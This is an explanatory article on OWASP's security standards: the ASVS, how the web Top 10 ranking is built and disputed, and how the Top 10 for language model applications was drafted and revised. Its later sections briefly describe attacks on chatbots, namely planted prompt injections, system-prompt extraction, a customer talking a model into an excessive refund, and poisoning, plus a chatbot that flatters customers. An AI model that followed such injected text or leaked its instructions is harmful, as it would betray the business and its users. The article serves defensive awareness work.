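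The ASVS can even catch some cases of Insecure Design, the category that OWASP places beyond most testing. The shop's password reset asks for a birthday, and requirement 6.4.2 forbids "secret questions" of this kind, so a tester who sees the question records a fail. This doesn't require a tool that can work out that birthdays are easy to discover, because the standard already rules out such questions. The approach works only for mistakes that somebody has made before. If the shop invents a badly designed loyalty scheme, the ASVS may have no specific requirement that covers it.

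### Why fewer companies use it

There are no good figures comparing how much the two documents are used. OWASP reports 47,373 downloads of the ASVS and 3,683 stars on GitHub, the site where volunteers develop it, but a download doesn't show that anyone tested an application against the standard.

OWASP's archived page lists 14 organisations as users of the ASVS. Many are security or IT firms, including Aspect Security and Booz Allen Hamilton, which employed the beta's authors. One exception is Brazil's federal data processing service. The Top 10's early adopters were more varied. More recently, the ASVS has gained some institutional support. CREST, an accreditation body for security testers, accredits firms to test applications against it, and the App Defense Alliance, an industry group, based its web application requirements on it.

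The standard's length is the most obvious obstacle to using it. GitHub's *How to define security requirements for your OSS project* (2021) called more than 200 requirements "daunting for a small-to-medium-sized project" and suggested using the chapters to draw up a shorter checklist. The length also adds to the work of testing. In *Improving your application security with the OWASP ASVS*, the security firm NCC Group estimates that a full test would take person-months, and says most of the organisations it helps with ASVS testing use only a small subset of the controls. NCC Group sells such tests, but it has little reason to exaggerate how rarely clients buy the full version.

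Another obstacle is the skill needed to test against the standard, which sets requirements but doesn't supply test cases, as Prutchi points out in *OWASP ASVS Demystified*. For example, 8.2.2 doesn't include an instruction to open two accounts. Prutchi, who has also served in the ASVS working group, went through all 278 requirements of an earlier version to help companies write their own tests. OWASP's *ASVS Index* links the standard's sections to practical "cheat sheets", though many of these explain how to prevent a flaw, not how to test for one.

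The maintainers have accepted much of this criticism. They said they wanted 5.0 to "increase usability and lower the barrier to entry", and the main result is a smaller Level 1. They also cut the explanations around the requirements, saying "we don't think anyone is reading it", and planned a short "ASVS lite".

A small company can now reach Level 1 of the standard by meeting about half as many requirements as before, but some of the other changes make the standard harder to use. Version 5.0 says that testing from outside is not enough, so even at Level 1 the company has to show the tester its documents or source code. The roadmap adds that only Levels 2 and 3 should prove compliance, so a company that stops at Level 1 has less to show its customers than before.

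The subsets that NCC Group's clients use also make tests harder to compare. In its early years the ASVS project discouraged in-between labels such as "ASVS Level 1B+". Yardeni now describes the standard as "forkable", meaning that organisations may adapt it to their needs. This is sensible for a company's own use, but it brings back some of the problem that Boberski set out to solve, since two tests "based on the ASVS" can again differ greatly in coverage. OWASP doesn't endorse or accredit the organisations it lists as users, so buyers have to find out what a test covered. Because the requirements are numbered, a tester can easily give them a list of the ones she checked, with a verdict for each.

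## How is the web ranking produced, and who decides what goes on it?

In spring 2017 OWASP published a draft of the next web Top 10 with two new entries. Underprotected APIs, in tenth place, covered the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. Insufficient Attack Protection, in seventh, covered applications that couldn't detect and respond to attacks. The two entries started an argument about who controlled the list, and by the end of the year the project had new leaders and a new method.

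### The draft of 2017

Under the draft, even if our web shop had no flaws in its code, it would still have had a Top 10 problem if it couldn't detect and block attackers. The quickest fix would have been to buy a product that could. In *OWASP Top 10 2017*, a talk that uses material from van der Stock, Johansson reports that critics summed up both new entries as "failure to buy a tool".

Critics also complained, Johansson records, that the entry came from a vendor that set the standard and also owned the market for the tool. They meant Contrast Security, which sold runtime application self-protection (RASP), software that runs inside an application and blocks attacks. Its chief technology officer at the time, Jeff Williams, had co-written the first Top 10. Dave Wichers, who led the project, had worked with Williams at Aspect Security, which OWASP (2024) credits as the sponsor of the editions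 from 2003 to 2013.

Williams replied, in a statement that Contrast Security republished, that critics had made similar accusations in 2013, when OWASP added the use of libraries with known flaws, which he said had turned out to be an obvious and serious problem. He wrote that more than 20 vendors sold RASP and that both of his companies gained far more from entries such as SQL injection. He also said that OWASP had always asked experts for ideas that would get developers ahead of a problem. He gave the example of CSRF, which he described as still "supported by tons of data", but the final list dropped it a few months later because it had become too rare.

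His point about the other entries is only partly convincing. Every company that sells security testing benefits when SQL injection is on the list, while a much smaller group sold what the seventh entry called for. Still, neither Johansson's talk nor OWASP's account contains evidence that Williams wanted the entry to increase sales. OWASP (2017) published a defence of the draft by the staff member who oversaw its projects. He said that he had seen no violation of the rules, that the call for data had been public since May 2016, and that anyone could download the results. The data was open, as he said, but that didn't answer the objection, because Williams was defending the new entry as an expert's proposal, not a finding from the data.

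Another objection, from John Steven and others, was that the list mixed vulnerabilities with missing defences. An SQL injection flaw is a mistake in the shop's program, whereas a missing alarm is a defence the shop never built. Williams thought the distinction depended on what people expect from their code.

Wichers took the dispute to an OWASP summit in London in June. According to OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Methodology and Data* (2017), participants decided on "a vulnerability view" with up to two forward-looking entries. Both disputed entries were removed. Williams and Wichers stepped down and handed the project to van der Stock, who brought in Neil Smithline, Torsten Gigler and Brian Glas. Glas had impressed van der Stock by analysing the draft's data in his spare time. In Contrast Security's *Behind-the-Scenes Observations on the 2021 OWASP Top Ten* (2021), Glas dated the handover to mid-2016,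 but this must be a mistake, since OWASP still named Wichers as leader in May 2017.

The new leaders reopened the call for data and ended up with results from about 114,000 applications. To fill the two empty places, they ran a survey from 2 August to 18 September asking people to rank the four candidates they most wanted on the list. They received 516 answers.

| Survey place | Candidate | Score | What OWASP did with it |
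|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exposure of private information | 748 | Put it under Sensitive Data Exposure |
| 2 | Cryptographic failures | 584 | Put it under Sensitive Data Exposure |
| 3 | Deserialization of untrusted data (rebuilding a program's objects from data that an attacker may have altered) | 514 | Gave it eighth place |
| 4 | Authorization bypass through a user-controlled key (the customer who changes a number and sees a stranger's orders) | 493 | Put it under Broken Access Control |
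| 5 | Insufficient logging and monitoring | 440 | Gave it tenth place |

The two candidates that won places on the list came third and fifth in the vote. OWASP sensibly passed over the other three because they fitted into categories already on the list. The survey gave several hundred people a say, but the list's leaders chose the candidates, from issues that had nearly qualified before or that people had mentioned in feedback, and decided how to use the results.

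Insufficient logging, the fifth-placed candidate, is a slightly odd choice for a list that had just adopted a vulnerability view. Johansson's talk describes it as "a missing or ineffective control", which is what Steven had objected to in the draft. Its inclusion addressed part of Williams's concern, that attackers could keep trying without anyone noticing, but in a form that a company could fix without buying RASP.

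### From test results to a list

OWASP still broadly follows its 2017 method, using contributed test data to choose most of the list and a survey to choose up to two entries.

Suppose a testing company examined 1,000 applications in 2024 and found SQL injection in 30 of them. Under its plan for the 2025 edition, OWASP asks the company for the year, the number of applications tested, and the number affected by each type of weakness. The company can add details such as the programming language, the industry, and whether people or tools did most of the testing. OWASP divides 30 by 1,000 to get an *incidence rate* of 3% for SQL injection.

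The project leaders then group the weakness types into categories, which takes judgement and a lot of time. Glas recalls "relatively endless debates" among the four leaders in 2021, and OWASP says the grouping for 2025 took several months and could have gone on for longer. The leaders capped each category at 40 weakness types and preferred root causes to symptoms where they could. In 2021, this preference led them to rename Sensitive Data Exposure, which describes a symptom, as Cryptographic Failures.

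OWASP says it groups weakness types, instead of ranking them singly as MITRE's Top 25 does, because some weaknesses don't exist in every programming language and different testers file the same flaw under different CWE numbers. Glas adds that the 2017 categories were so narrow that some languages or frameworks had already eliminated a few of them, but trainers still had to teach all ten for compliance.

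The other half of what OWASP calls "the risk equation" is how easy a weakness is to exploit and how much harm it does. To measure these, OWASP takes about 175,000 entries in the CVE register whose weakness type is known and averages their CVSS exploit and impact scores for each type. This method relies less on opinion than the one used in 2017, when OWASP relied on "consensus estimates" on a scale from 1 to 3.

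The CVE register leaves out most custom code, so the scores come largely from flaws in widely used products. OWASP also has to mix two versions of the scoring system. Impact scores are almost one and a half points higher on average in version 3 than in version 2, so a weakness type's average depends partly on how many of its entries have the newer score. OWASP left out version 4 because it no longer provides separate exploit and impact scores in a convenient form. In 2021, the category Vulnerable and Outdated Components had no matching CVE entries, so OWASP gave it default exploit and impact scores of 5.0.

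For 2025, OWASP ranked 12 categories by the data and then used the survey to promote or highlight two. But its account of the method omits the equation, so readers can't tell how it weighted incidence against exploitability and impact. Johansson came closest to giving a formula in a talk, saying that the leaders ordered the 2017 list by CVSS multiplied by either the survey result or the test data.

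### Counting flaws and counting applications

Before 2017, OWASP mainly collected *frequency*, the total number of flaws that testers found. The switch to incidence can reverse a ranking, as these invented results from 100 web shops show.

| Weakness | Shops affected | Flaws in each affected shop | Total flaws | Place by flaws | Place by shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 12 | 150 | 1,800 | 1 | 3 |
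| Factory password still in use | 25 | 4 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Customers can open strangers' orders | 40 | 2 | 80 | 3 | 1 |

If OWASP counts flaws, cross-site scripting leads by a wide margin, because a careless programmer may repeat the same mistake on every page. Yet most of the shops don't have it. The right-hand column is the better guide to what is likely to be wrong with the next shop.

Frequency also depends on who does the testing. A scanner reports each of the 150 faulty pages separately, while a human tester usually writes one finding with a few examples. If people had tested the twelve shops with cross-site scripting, the total would have been 12 instead of 1,800, and the weakness would have fallen from first place to last without any change to the shops. The incidence rate is 12% either way. This was a problem for OWASP in 2017, when it wanted to combine results from tools and people.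 More than 40 organisations sent data, but many sent only frequencies, and OWASP could use only 23 of the contributions. A few of those implied that more than 100% of applications had a weakness, so OWASP reduced those figures to 100%.

Incidence also has a drawback, because it doesn't measure how widespread a weakness is within an application. OWASP accepts this, and says that an application with four instances of a weakness counts the same as one with 4,000.

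A more serious problem is that an application nobody checked for a weakness may count as free of it. OWASP's plan divides the number of affected applications by all the applications tested in the data set, and contributors don't have to say which weaknesses they tested for. Suppose a company tests 1,000 applications, checks 350 of them for weak encryption and finds it in 35. The rate is 10% among the applications it checked, but 3.5% under OWASP's formula. The gap could be large in practice. *A02:2021*, a copy of OWASP's page on Cryptographic Failures in the 2021 edition, gives an average testing coverage of about 35% for the weaknesses in that category.

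### More data, fewer voters

The amount of test data has grown enormously since 2017, but the survey has shrunk.

| | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 114,000 | Over 500,000 | Over 2.8 million |
| Weakness types in the data | About 35 | Nearly 400 | 589 |
| Data contributors | 23 | 13 | 12 named, several anonymous |
| Survey answers | 516 | Nearly 450 | 221 |

*Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, a news story reposted on longform.social, gives the number of survey answers for 2025. If it is right, OWASP had about 25 times as many applications as in 2017 but fewer than half as many voters, although the survey could still decide two of the ten places.

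OWASP has improved the ranking by collecting data on a wider range of weakness types. For 2017, it asked contributors about a fixed list of 35, and Glas admits that a broader list would probably have brought other kinds of flaw onto the Top 10. Since 2021, contributors have been free to report any type they track.

A sample of 2.8 million applications gives precise results for those applications, but its size doesn't correct for how they entered the sample. It includes only applications whose owners paid for testing or used a testing product, and the results include only what the testers could find. Scanning more applications won't reveal a design flaw that scanners can't recognise. OWASP's introduction also doesn't give the number of applications each contributor supplied, so one or two large vendors may account for most of the total.

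Almost all the data comes from the security industry, because few other organisations test thousands of applications. Twelve of the 13 contributors in 2021 were application security companies, and the contributors for 2025 include Veracode, Semgrep, Sonar, Wallarm and Contrast Security. A vendor can influence the ranking without falsifying anything, just by being good at finding certain flaws. In 2017, for example, XML External Entities, a flaw in how programs read a common file format, entered the list in fourth place. OWASP says the data supporting its inclusion came primarily from tools that analyse source code. In the 2021 list, OWASP merged the category into Security Misconfiguration.

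The project still has some of the personal and financial ties that people complained about in 2017. Autodesk, a maker of design software, sponsored the 2017 edition, but Secure Code Warrior, a security training company, sponsored the next one. Glas, a professor of computer science who has done much of the data analysis, was a part-time consultant and adviser to Contrast's research group in 2021. None of this shows that anyone skewed the ranking, and it would be hard to run the project without people who work in the field. But these ties make the missing equation more of a problem, because outsiders can't check the ranking by repeating the calculation.

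### Does the 2025 order follow from the data?

A partial check is possible for the top four categories, because OWASP has published an average incidence rate for each.

| Place in 2025 | Category | Average incidence rate | Weakness types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken Access Control | 3.73% | 40 |
| 2 | Security Misconfiguration | 3.00% | 16 |
| 3 | Software Supply Chain Failures | 5.19% | 5 |
| 4 | Cryptographic Failures | 3.80% | 32 |

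By incidence alone, supply chain failures would come first and cryptographic failures second, followed by access control and misconfiguration.

Cryptographic Failures has an incidence rate only about 2% higher, in relative terms, than Broken Access Control. If OWASP multiplies incidence by severity, a slightly higher severity score is enough to put Broken Access Control ahead. Misconfiguration would need a severity score about 27% higher than that of Cryptographic Failures to overtake it, a larger but still possible difference.

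The third-place ranking of supply chain failures is harder to explain. OWASP's introduction says the category has the fewest occurrences in the data, which suggests a lower rank. But the category's own page in OWASP's document repository says it has the highest average incidence rate, at 5.19%, which someone has proposed correcting to 5.72%. Gooding (2025) also reported 5.19%, from the draft.

A weakness can have a higher incidence rate than another but fewer occurrences. If testers check 100 applications for one weakness and find it in five, the rate is 5%. If they check 100,000 for another and find it in 3,000, the rate is 3%, but there are 600 times as many occurrences. OWASP says that supply chain failures are difficult to test for, and the page gives the rate for cases in which contributors had "tested and reported" them.

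According to OWASP, supply chain failures also have the highest average exploit and impact scores. A category that leads on incidence, exploitability and impact should come first under any formula that adds or multiplies the three, whatever the weights, but supply chain failures came third. OWASP must therefore have used something besides these averages, perhaps the small number of occurrences or the leaders' judgement. Some caution about the scores was reasonable, because the exploit and impact averages come from only 11 CVE entries.

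In the survey, by contrast, half of the respondents ranked supply chain failures first, or about 110 of 221 people. It isn't entirely clear which two categories owe their places to the survey, because OWASP and its leaders credit it in connection with three. OWASP says the respondents voted Logging & Alerting Failures onto the list, and Glas told the reporter that the survey, not the data, got Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions onto it. Most likely, these two took the reserved places, while supply chain failures qualified on the data and the vote raised their rank. Similarly, in 2021, Vulnerable and Outdated Components came second in the survey but had enough data to qualify without it.

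OWASP writes that on average 3.73% of applications had "one or more" of the 40 weaknesses in Broken Access Control. This figure appears to be an average across the separate weakness types, not the share of applications with any access control problem. For example, if a category has two weaknesses, one found in 6% of applications and the other in 2%, the average is 4%, although at least 6% of applications have one or the other.

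The leaders can affect the ranking by choosing which weaknesses to average together. A category with one weakness that affects 12% of applications and four that affect 1% each has an average of 3.2%. If the leaders move the four rare weaknesses to other categories, the average rises to 12%, even though the applications are no less secure. A broad category such as Broken Access Control, with 40 weakness types, probably includes many rare ones that lower its average. It has an advantage if OWASP uses total occurrences instead, as it did when it explained the category's first place in 2021.

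Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* points to a "wilder stat" about the same category, a figure of 100% of the applications tested. OWASP probably meant that contributors had tested every application *for* some form of broken access control, because the corresponding figure in 2021, 94%, was the share of applications tested for it. Many readers have taken the 100% to mean that every application had the flaw, but the number of occurrences is too low for that. A personal blog that repeats OWASP's statistics for the category gives 1,839,701 occurrences, which would cover only about 66% of the 2.8 million applications even if each was in a different one.

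### How much depends on the formula?

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have studied this question for MITRE's Top 25, which has a published formula. The 2019 version gave each weakness type a score of

`frequency × severity × 100`

where frequency is the number of CVE entries with that weakness and severity is their average CVSS score. MITRE rescaled both to run from 0 to 1, so they appear to count equally.

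In *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses*, Galhardo, Mell and colleagues (2020) applied the formula to 17,308 vulnerabilities from 2019 and found that severity had little effect on the scores. The scores had a correlation of 0.98 with frequency and 0.18 with severity, where 1 would be a perfect match. The 20 top-scoring weaknesses were the 20 most frequent, and only one of the ten most severe was among them.

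Frequency affects the ranking more than severity does because a few weaknesses are extremely common and most are rare, while average severity varies much less. Cross-site scripting had 1,571 entries and an average severity of 5.83, while SQL injection had 397 entries and an average severity of 8.89. Cross-site scripting was about four times as frequent, but SQL injection was only about one and a half times as severe, so multiplying frequency by severity puts cross-site scripting well ahead.

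Galhardo and colleagues proposed taking the logarithm of the frequency twice, which reduces the gaps between large numbers. This turns 1,571 into about 2.00 and 397 into about 1.79, so a fourfold lead shrinks to about 12% and severity can determine the order. They also ranked broad and specific weaknesses in separate lists. In the list of specific weaknesses, SQL injection rose to first from sixth in MITRE's ranking, while cross-site scripting fell from second to outside the top 20.

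This doesn't prove that their order is right. The researchers say there is no ground truth for how to combine frequency with severity, and the double logarithm is also a choice. But one of the best-known flaws on the web made the top 20 under one defensible formula and not under another.

Mell and Gueye (2020), in *A Suite of Metrics for Calculating the Most Significant Security Relevant Software Flaw Types*, found that the way vulnerabilities are grouped also affects the ranking. Analysts label each vulnerability with the most specific weakness that fits, so the counts for broader weaknesses leave out vulnerabilities that also belong to them. When Mell and Gueye included these, the average count per weakness rose from about 88 vulnerabilities to 295. Among the 36 broad weaknesses, about a third of all pairs changed places in the frequency ranking. Mell and Gueye also ranked the same weaknesses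 by how easy they were to exploit, and this order differed from the frequency order more than two random orders typically differ from each other.

MITRE still faces the grouping problem. Its *2025 key insights* (2025) notes that Improper Privilege Management had 219 vulnerabilities that year. If all its more specific types had been included, it would have had 633 and probably stayed in the Top 25.

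Neither NIST study tests OWASP's list, and the results don't carry over directly. OWASP uses incidence instead of raw counts, and its category averages are close together, so frequency is less likely to outweigh the other factors. But with averages this close, almost any change in the weights or the grouping can swap categories such as Broken Access Control and Cryptographic Failures, which differ by 0.07 percentage points. OWASP also avoids ranking cross-site scripting against SQL injection by putting both under Injection. It describes cross-site scripting as frequent with a low impact and SQL injection as rare with a high impact, so an average for the category describes neither well.

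A company that makes its own list can get yet another order. Wallarm, a security vendor that later contributed data to OWASP, once ranked the categories by multiplying their average CVSS score by the number of published security bulletins. This is the same as adding up the scores, so a category with many mild flaws can rank above one with a few severe ones. Wallarm expected Injection to lead OWASP's list for years, but OWASP moved it to third in 2021.

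The shop's owner would be unwise to spend money on access control before cryptography just because access control ranks first and cryptography fourth. The evidence that both are common problems is stronger than the evidence for their order.

### What the data can't show yet

OWASP admits that its data is out of date by the time it is published. Someone first has to discover a new kind of flaw and work out how to test for it. Toolmakers then automate the test, and their customers run it on enough applications to produce a meaningful rate. OWASP says this takes from weeks to years. For the 2025 edition it asked for results going back to 2021, so some were about four years old when the draft came out.

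The survey is meant to make up for the delay. Supply chain attacks show why OWASP needs it. Tanya Janca, one of the project's leaders, says that attackers now target developers' workstations and the systems that build and deliver software, as well as the libraries developers download. A scan of the finished application may find nothing wrong, but a practitioner who has just dealt with such an attack can report it the same week. Glas argues that a purely data-driven list would be inaccurate because "it would only be looking into the past."

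It is harder to tell whether the respondents predict risks well. Their first choice in 2021 was server-side request forgery, which had a relatively low incidence rate in the data. OWASP ranked it tenth, then merged it into Broken Access Control four years later. Logging has stayed on the list in every edition since 2017, but OWASP says it will always be underrepresented in the data, so the data can never be used to check whether the respondents were right about it.

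In 2025 the leaders also included a section on next steps, which describes three issues that almost made the list. Two are familiar, a lack of application resilience and failures in memory management. The third is "Inappropriate Trust in AI Generated Code", also known as vibe coding, in which a developer accepts what an AI model writes without properly checking it. Janca said the team had no data showing that such code causes significantly more risk than code written by people, but added the section because of community feedback and professional experience. She advises developers to read and fully understand AI-generated code before they use it.

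This resembles the case for Insufficient Attack Protection in 2017, when experts also saw a problem coming and wanted to warn people early. But the AI note has no rank and recommends careful reading, so a company can't fail one of the ten categories because of it. The advice would be sensible even if AI-generated code turned out to be no worse than other code.

OWASP couldn't have answered the question from its data in any case, because its form for contributors has fields for the programming language, region and industry, but none for whether a person or an AI model wrote the code.

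## How was the Top 10 for language model applications made and first revised?

When OWASP began a list for language model applications in 2023, it had no test results to base a ranking on. ChatGPT was a few months old, and most companies were just starting to build products on models like it. One man wrote the first draft with help from ChatGPT.

Steve Wilson used ChatGPT to draft a Top 10 for language model applications while he was chief product officer at Contrast Security, the company at the centre of the 2017 dispute over the web list. He describes the process in "The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications", a chapter in an O'Reilly book. He collected research papers and blog posts about language model security and used ChatGPT to summarise them. He then showed it a few entries from the web Top 10 and asked for a draft in the same format. He sent the result to his colleague Jeff Williams,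 who had co-written the first web list, without telling him that ChatGPT had written most of it. Williams encouraged him to continue.

Wilson wrote version 0.1 alone over a weekend, and OWASP approved the project in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means*. He had expected 10 or 15 people to be interested, but 260 had signed up by the time he spoke to the security company ReversingLabs. The group had agreed to finish a first version in eight weeks because developers had so little guidance.

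### What the first draft contained

ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk* lists all ten entries of the first draft. The right-hand column shows what had happened to each entry by October 2023.

| First draft | What became of it |
|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injections | Kept in first place |
| 2. Data leakage | Kept, later as Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| 3. Inadequate sandboxing | Survived only as advice under other entries |
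| 4. Unauthorized code execution | Became a possible result of Insecure Output Handling |
| 5. Server-side request forgery | Became a possible result of Insecure Output Handling |
| 6. Overreliance on generated content | Kept |
| 7. Inadequate AI alignment | Dropped |
| 8. Insufficient access controls | Probably became Permission Issues, then part of Insecure Plugin Design |
| 9. Improper error handling | Dropped |
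| 10. Training data poisoning | Kept, in third place |

The numbering is probably right, because the next draft still contained stray references to "LLM03:2023 - Inadequate Sandboxing" and "LLM10:2023 - Training Data Poisoning". It is less clear how much of ChatGPT's text remained by this stage.

The draft included an entry on AI alignment, which defined the problem as a model whose objectives and behaviour don't match its intended use. Our shop, for example, might want a chatbot that solves customers' problems but get one that tells them whatever pleases them. *New reference standard on LLM application security started*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urged alignment researchers to join the project. But version 0.5, released on 1 July, no longer included the entry. OWASP (2023) announced that it had kept and improved half of the original entries and replaced the rest, but didn't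 explain why it dropped any particular one.

One of the new entries, Excessive Agency, dealt with part of the same problem in a way that developers could act on. It covered harmful actions by a model, whatever their cause, and advised developers to put limits in the systems the model connects to. In version 0.5, OWASP (2023) gave an example that fits our shop. A company instructs its customer service model to refund no more than one month's fees, and a customer talks it into refunding 100 years' worth. The remedy is to program the limit into the refund system. A tester can check the limit there, but has no comparable way to check whether a model has the right objectives.

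### From draft to version 1.1

Version 1.0 followed in early August 2023, and Paganini (2023) reported it on the 3rd in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!* According to version 1.1, dated 16 October (OWASP, 2023), the group's members brainstormed for a month and wrote up 43 threats, then cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. Small teams refined each entry and opened it to public review.

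Between July and August, the group merged Permission Issues into Insecure Plugin Design, keeping two of the Permission Issues examples almost word for word. It gave the free place on the list to Model Theft. Version 1.1 kept the same ten entries in the same order.

The ranking was based on judgement. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos and a member of the core team, told Infosecurity Magazine that prompt injection came first because developers face it whatever model they use. Insecure Plugin Design ranked lower because it only affects applications with plugins, small programs that the model can call. Sotiropoulos also wanted to link the list to the CVE register, but said the register would have to change to cover flaws that attackers exploit using ordinary language.

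Government bodies soon used the list. The US Department of Health and Human Services cited version 0.5 in an advisory that July, although OWASP presented that version as a preview.

### What the ten entries rested on

The examples from the shop in this table are invented. The last column gives the main evidence that OWASP cited in version 1.1.

| 2023 entry | What it could look like in the shop | Evidence OWASP cited |
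|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | A planted review makes the chatbot give out a discount code | Researchers' attacks on ChatGPT and other products |
| 2. Insecure Output Handling | The chatbot's reply contains a script, and the shop's page runs it | A published flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building such applications |
| 3. Training Data Poisoning | A rival plants false claims about the lamps in text that the model learns from | The corruption of Tay, an older Microsoft chatbot, and a demonstration with a doctored model |
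| 4. Model Denial of Service | Someone floods the chatbot with very long questions | Research on other neural networks, and an incident at the coding company Sourcegraph |
| 5. Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The shop downloads a model that somebody has tampered with | A data breach at OpenAI and a poisoned software package |
| 6. Sensitive Information Disclosure | The chatbot tells one customer another's address | A leak of Samsung's data through ChatGPT |
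| 7. Insecure Plugin Design | The order-lookup plugin runs any database command the model writes | Researchers' attacks on ChatGPT plugins |
| 8. Excessive Agency | The chatbot can refund any amount without approval | Mostly design advice and an invented example |
| 9. Overreliance | Staff honour a guarantee that the chatbot made up | A news site's faulty AI-written articles |
| 10. Model Theft | A thief copies a model that the shop has trained | The leak of Meta's LLaMA model |

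When the list first appeared, six of its entries cited something that had gone wrong outside a laboratory, and researchers had shown that prompt injection worked on real products. Wilson has since told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at the time, which is too strong.

But he is right that there was little evidence of criminals attacking language model applications. The OpenAI breach came from a vulnerable library, a familiar kind of flaw. At Sourcegraph, the attacker used a leaked administrator's token to change limits on how many requests users could make. Samsung's leak and the faulty articles didn't need an attacker. Excessive Agency had the weakest evidence of the ten entries.

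Wilson also recalls that prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers can largely avoid with enough care. The July draft fits his memory, because it recommended filtering out malicious prompts and didn't warn that filters would fail. By October, OWASP was telling readers that there was "no fool-proof prevention within the LLM", so it had dropped the comparison, at least in its published text.

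### How the project chose the 2025 list

The project originally hoped to publish version 2.0 in early 2024. That April, OWASP (2024) announced a timetable for voting on the old entries, proposing new ones and voting again, with publication on 1 October. Ads Dawson, who had led the work on version 1.1, took charge of the new list.

By June there were 34 proposals, many of them overlapping. The project's newsletter joked that the list might have to become a Top 40 (OWASP, 2024). The proposals included deepfakes, cloned voices and AI-assisted fraud, but none of these became an entry. They are ways of using AI to harm people more than flaws in a developer's application. Alignment returned as "Alignment & Value Mismatch" but didn't become an entry either. It now meant replies that break an organisation's policies, for example through profanity or bias.

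The first vote showed growing concern about agents, leaked instructions and *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which an application looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. By September the team had narrowed the field to 13 entries. Krishna Sankar, the editor of that month's newsletter, asked readers to vote for the entry on RAG (OWASP, 2024). In the final ballot, newsletter readers had until 15 October to choose ten of 12 candidates (OWASP, 2024).

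Such a vote measures what interested volunteers worry about, and Sankar's appeal shows how easily someone could campaign. The project had also asked organisations for data and said the new version would be based on it. But according to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders later said that every edition before 2026 was based on judgement. OWASP (2024) dates the finished list to 17 November 2024, about seven weeks behind schedule.

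### What changed in the 2025 edition

Eight of the ten entries remained in some form. The last column shows whether each revision was due to changes in products, evidence of attacks or editorial decisions, though several had more than one cause.

| 2025 entry | Place and name in 2023 | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | 1 | (same place) |
| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | Evidence: repeated leaks |
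| 3. Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 5 | Evidence: poisoned models and data |
| 4. Data and Model Poisoning | 3, Training Data Poisoning | Editorial: wider scope |
| 5. Improper Output Handling | 2, Insecure Output Handling | Editorial: new name |
| 6. Excessive Agency | 8 | Product: agents |
| 7. System Prompt Leakage | Part of Prompt Injection | Evidence, then an editorial decision to separate it |
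| 8. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | None | Product: RAG |
| 9. Misinformation | 9, Overreliance | Editorial: new focus |
| 10. Unbounded Consumption | 4, Model Denial of Service | Product: larger deployments; editorial: wider scope |
| (dropped) | 7, Insecure Plugin Design | Editorial |
| (dropped) | 10, Model Theft | Editorial |

In its press release, OWASP (2024) explained the two new entries and the changes to Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption. Wilson gave reasons for two more changes in Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. He said developers often assumed models would protect private data, but had seen repeated leaks. He called the AI supply chain "a dumpster fire of epic proportions", with real cases of poisoned models and data, whereas in 2023 its risks had been mostly theoretical. The reasons for the other changes must be inferred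 from the drafts and newsletters.

**Vector and Embedding Weaknesses** is the entry that most clearly reflects a new kind of product. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so a program can find related texts by comparing their numbers. Suppose the shop stores its help pages and supplier contracts together in this form. A customer who asks about lamp prices might get an answer based on a confidential contract, because the search matched the contract to the question and nobody had programmed it to check who was asking.

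Wilson said that some form of RAG had become the default design for companies' language model applications, and the press release mentions requests for guidance on securing it. The technique wasn't new in 2024. *OWASP's Updated Top 10 LLM Includes Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* explains that its author, Patrick Walsh of IronCore Labs, had thought the first edition missed a lot by leaving RAG out. So the project added the entry once enough people were using RAG.

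**System Prompt Leakage** concerns the system prompt, which is the developer's instructions to the model. If the shop's developer writes "never reveal the staff discount code LAMP40", a customer who gets the chatbot to repeat its instructions gets the code too. OWASP said it added the entry because of real exploits and strong demand from the community. The attack was already in version 1.1 as an example under Prompt Injection, so the new entry only gave it more attention. The July newsletter from OWASP (2024) had suggested dividing the subject among three existing entries. A separate entry probably made the advice easier to find, but it took one of the ten places and overlaps with other entries.

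Wilson didn't mind overlap. In the November newsletter, OWASP (2024) quoted him as saying that the document should get people thinking about risks, and that he had never seen it as a "mutually exclusive taxonomy". OWASP also called the list an awareness document there, as it has long called the web Top 10.

**Insecure Plugin Design** was still under discussion in October, and the press release doesn't explain why it disappeared. Other entries already covered much of it. The 2023 text on Excessive Agency dealt with plugins that had unnecessary functions or permissions, Supply Chain Vulnerabilities covered plugins from other companies, and the output entry required developers to check what the model passes on. A plugin that runs any database command the model writes is as dangerous in 2025 as it was in 2023, but a developer now has to look under several headings for the advice.

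**Model Theft** was also partly absorbed into another entry. An attacker can send a model many questions and use the answers to train an imitation. SC Media, in a series made with the OWASP project, puts this attack under Unbounded Consumption. Stealing the model's files has no obvious place in the revised list. That omission makes sense for our shop, which rents its model and has no files to steal, but it is a loss for a company that trains its own. Walsh had complained that the 2023 list concentrated on attacks that mattered to companies that make models, and he counted Model Theft among them.

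**Model Denial of Service** became Unbounded Consumption. The old entry was mainly about attackers who slow a service down, although it already mentioned high costs. The new one gives more weight to cost, including what Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* calls "Denial of Wallet". In such an attack, the shop's chatbot could answer every customer promptly while the attacker ran up thousands of dollars in fees. Sauter's *Beyond DoS* describes the change as one entry replacing another, whereas OWASP describes it as an expansion.

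**Overreliance** became Misinformation, which moved the emphasis from people's excessive trust in a model to the false statements it produces. One of the June proposals was to rewrite the old entry because it confused the two, since overreliance doesn't cause a model to invent things. If the shop's chatbot promises a ten-year guarantee that doesn't exist, the false promise is now the main problem. The 2023 entry already described such errors, so the change was an editorial correction.

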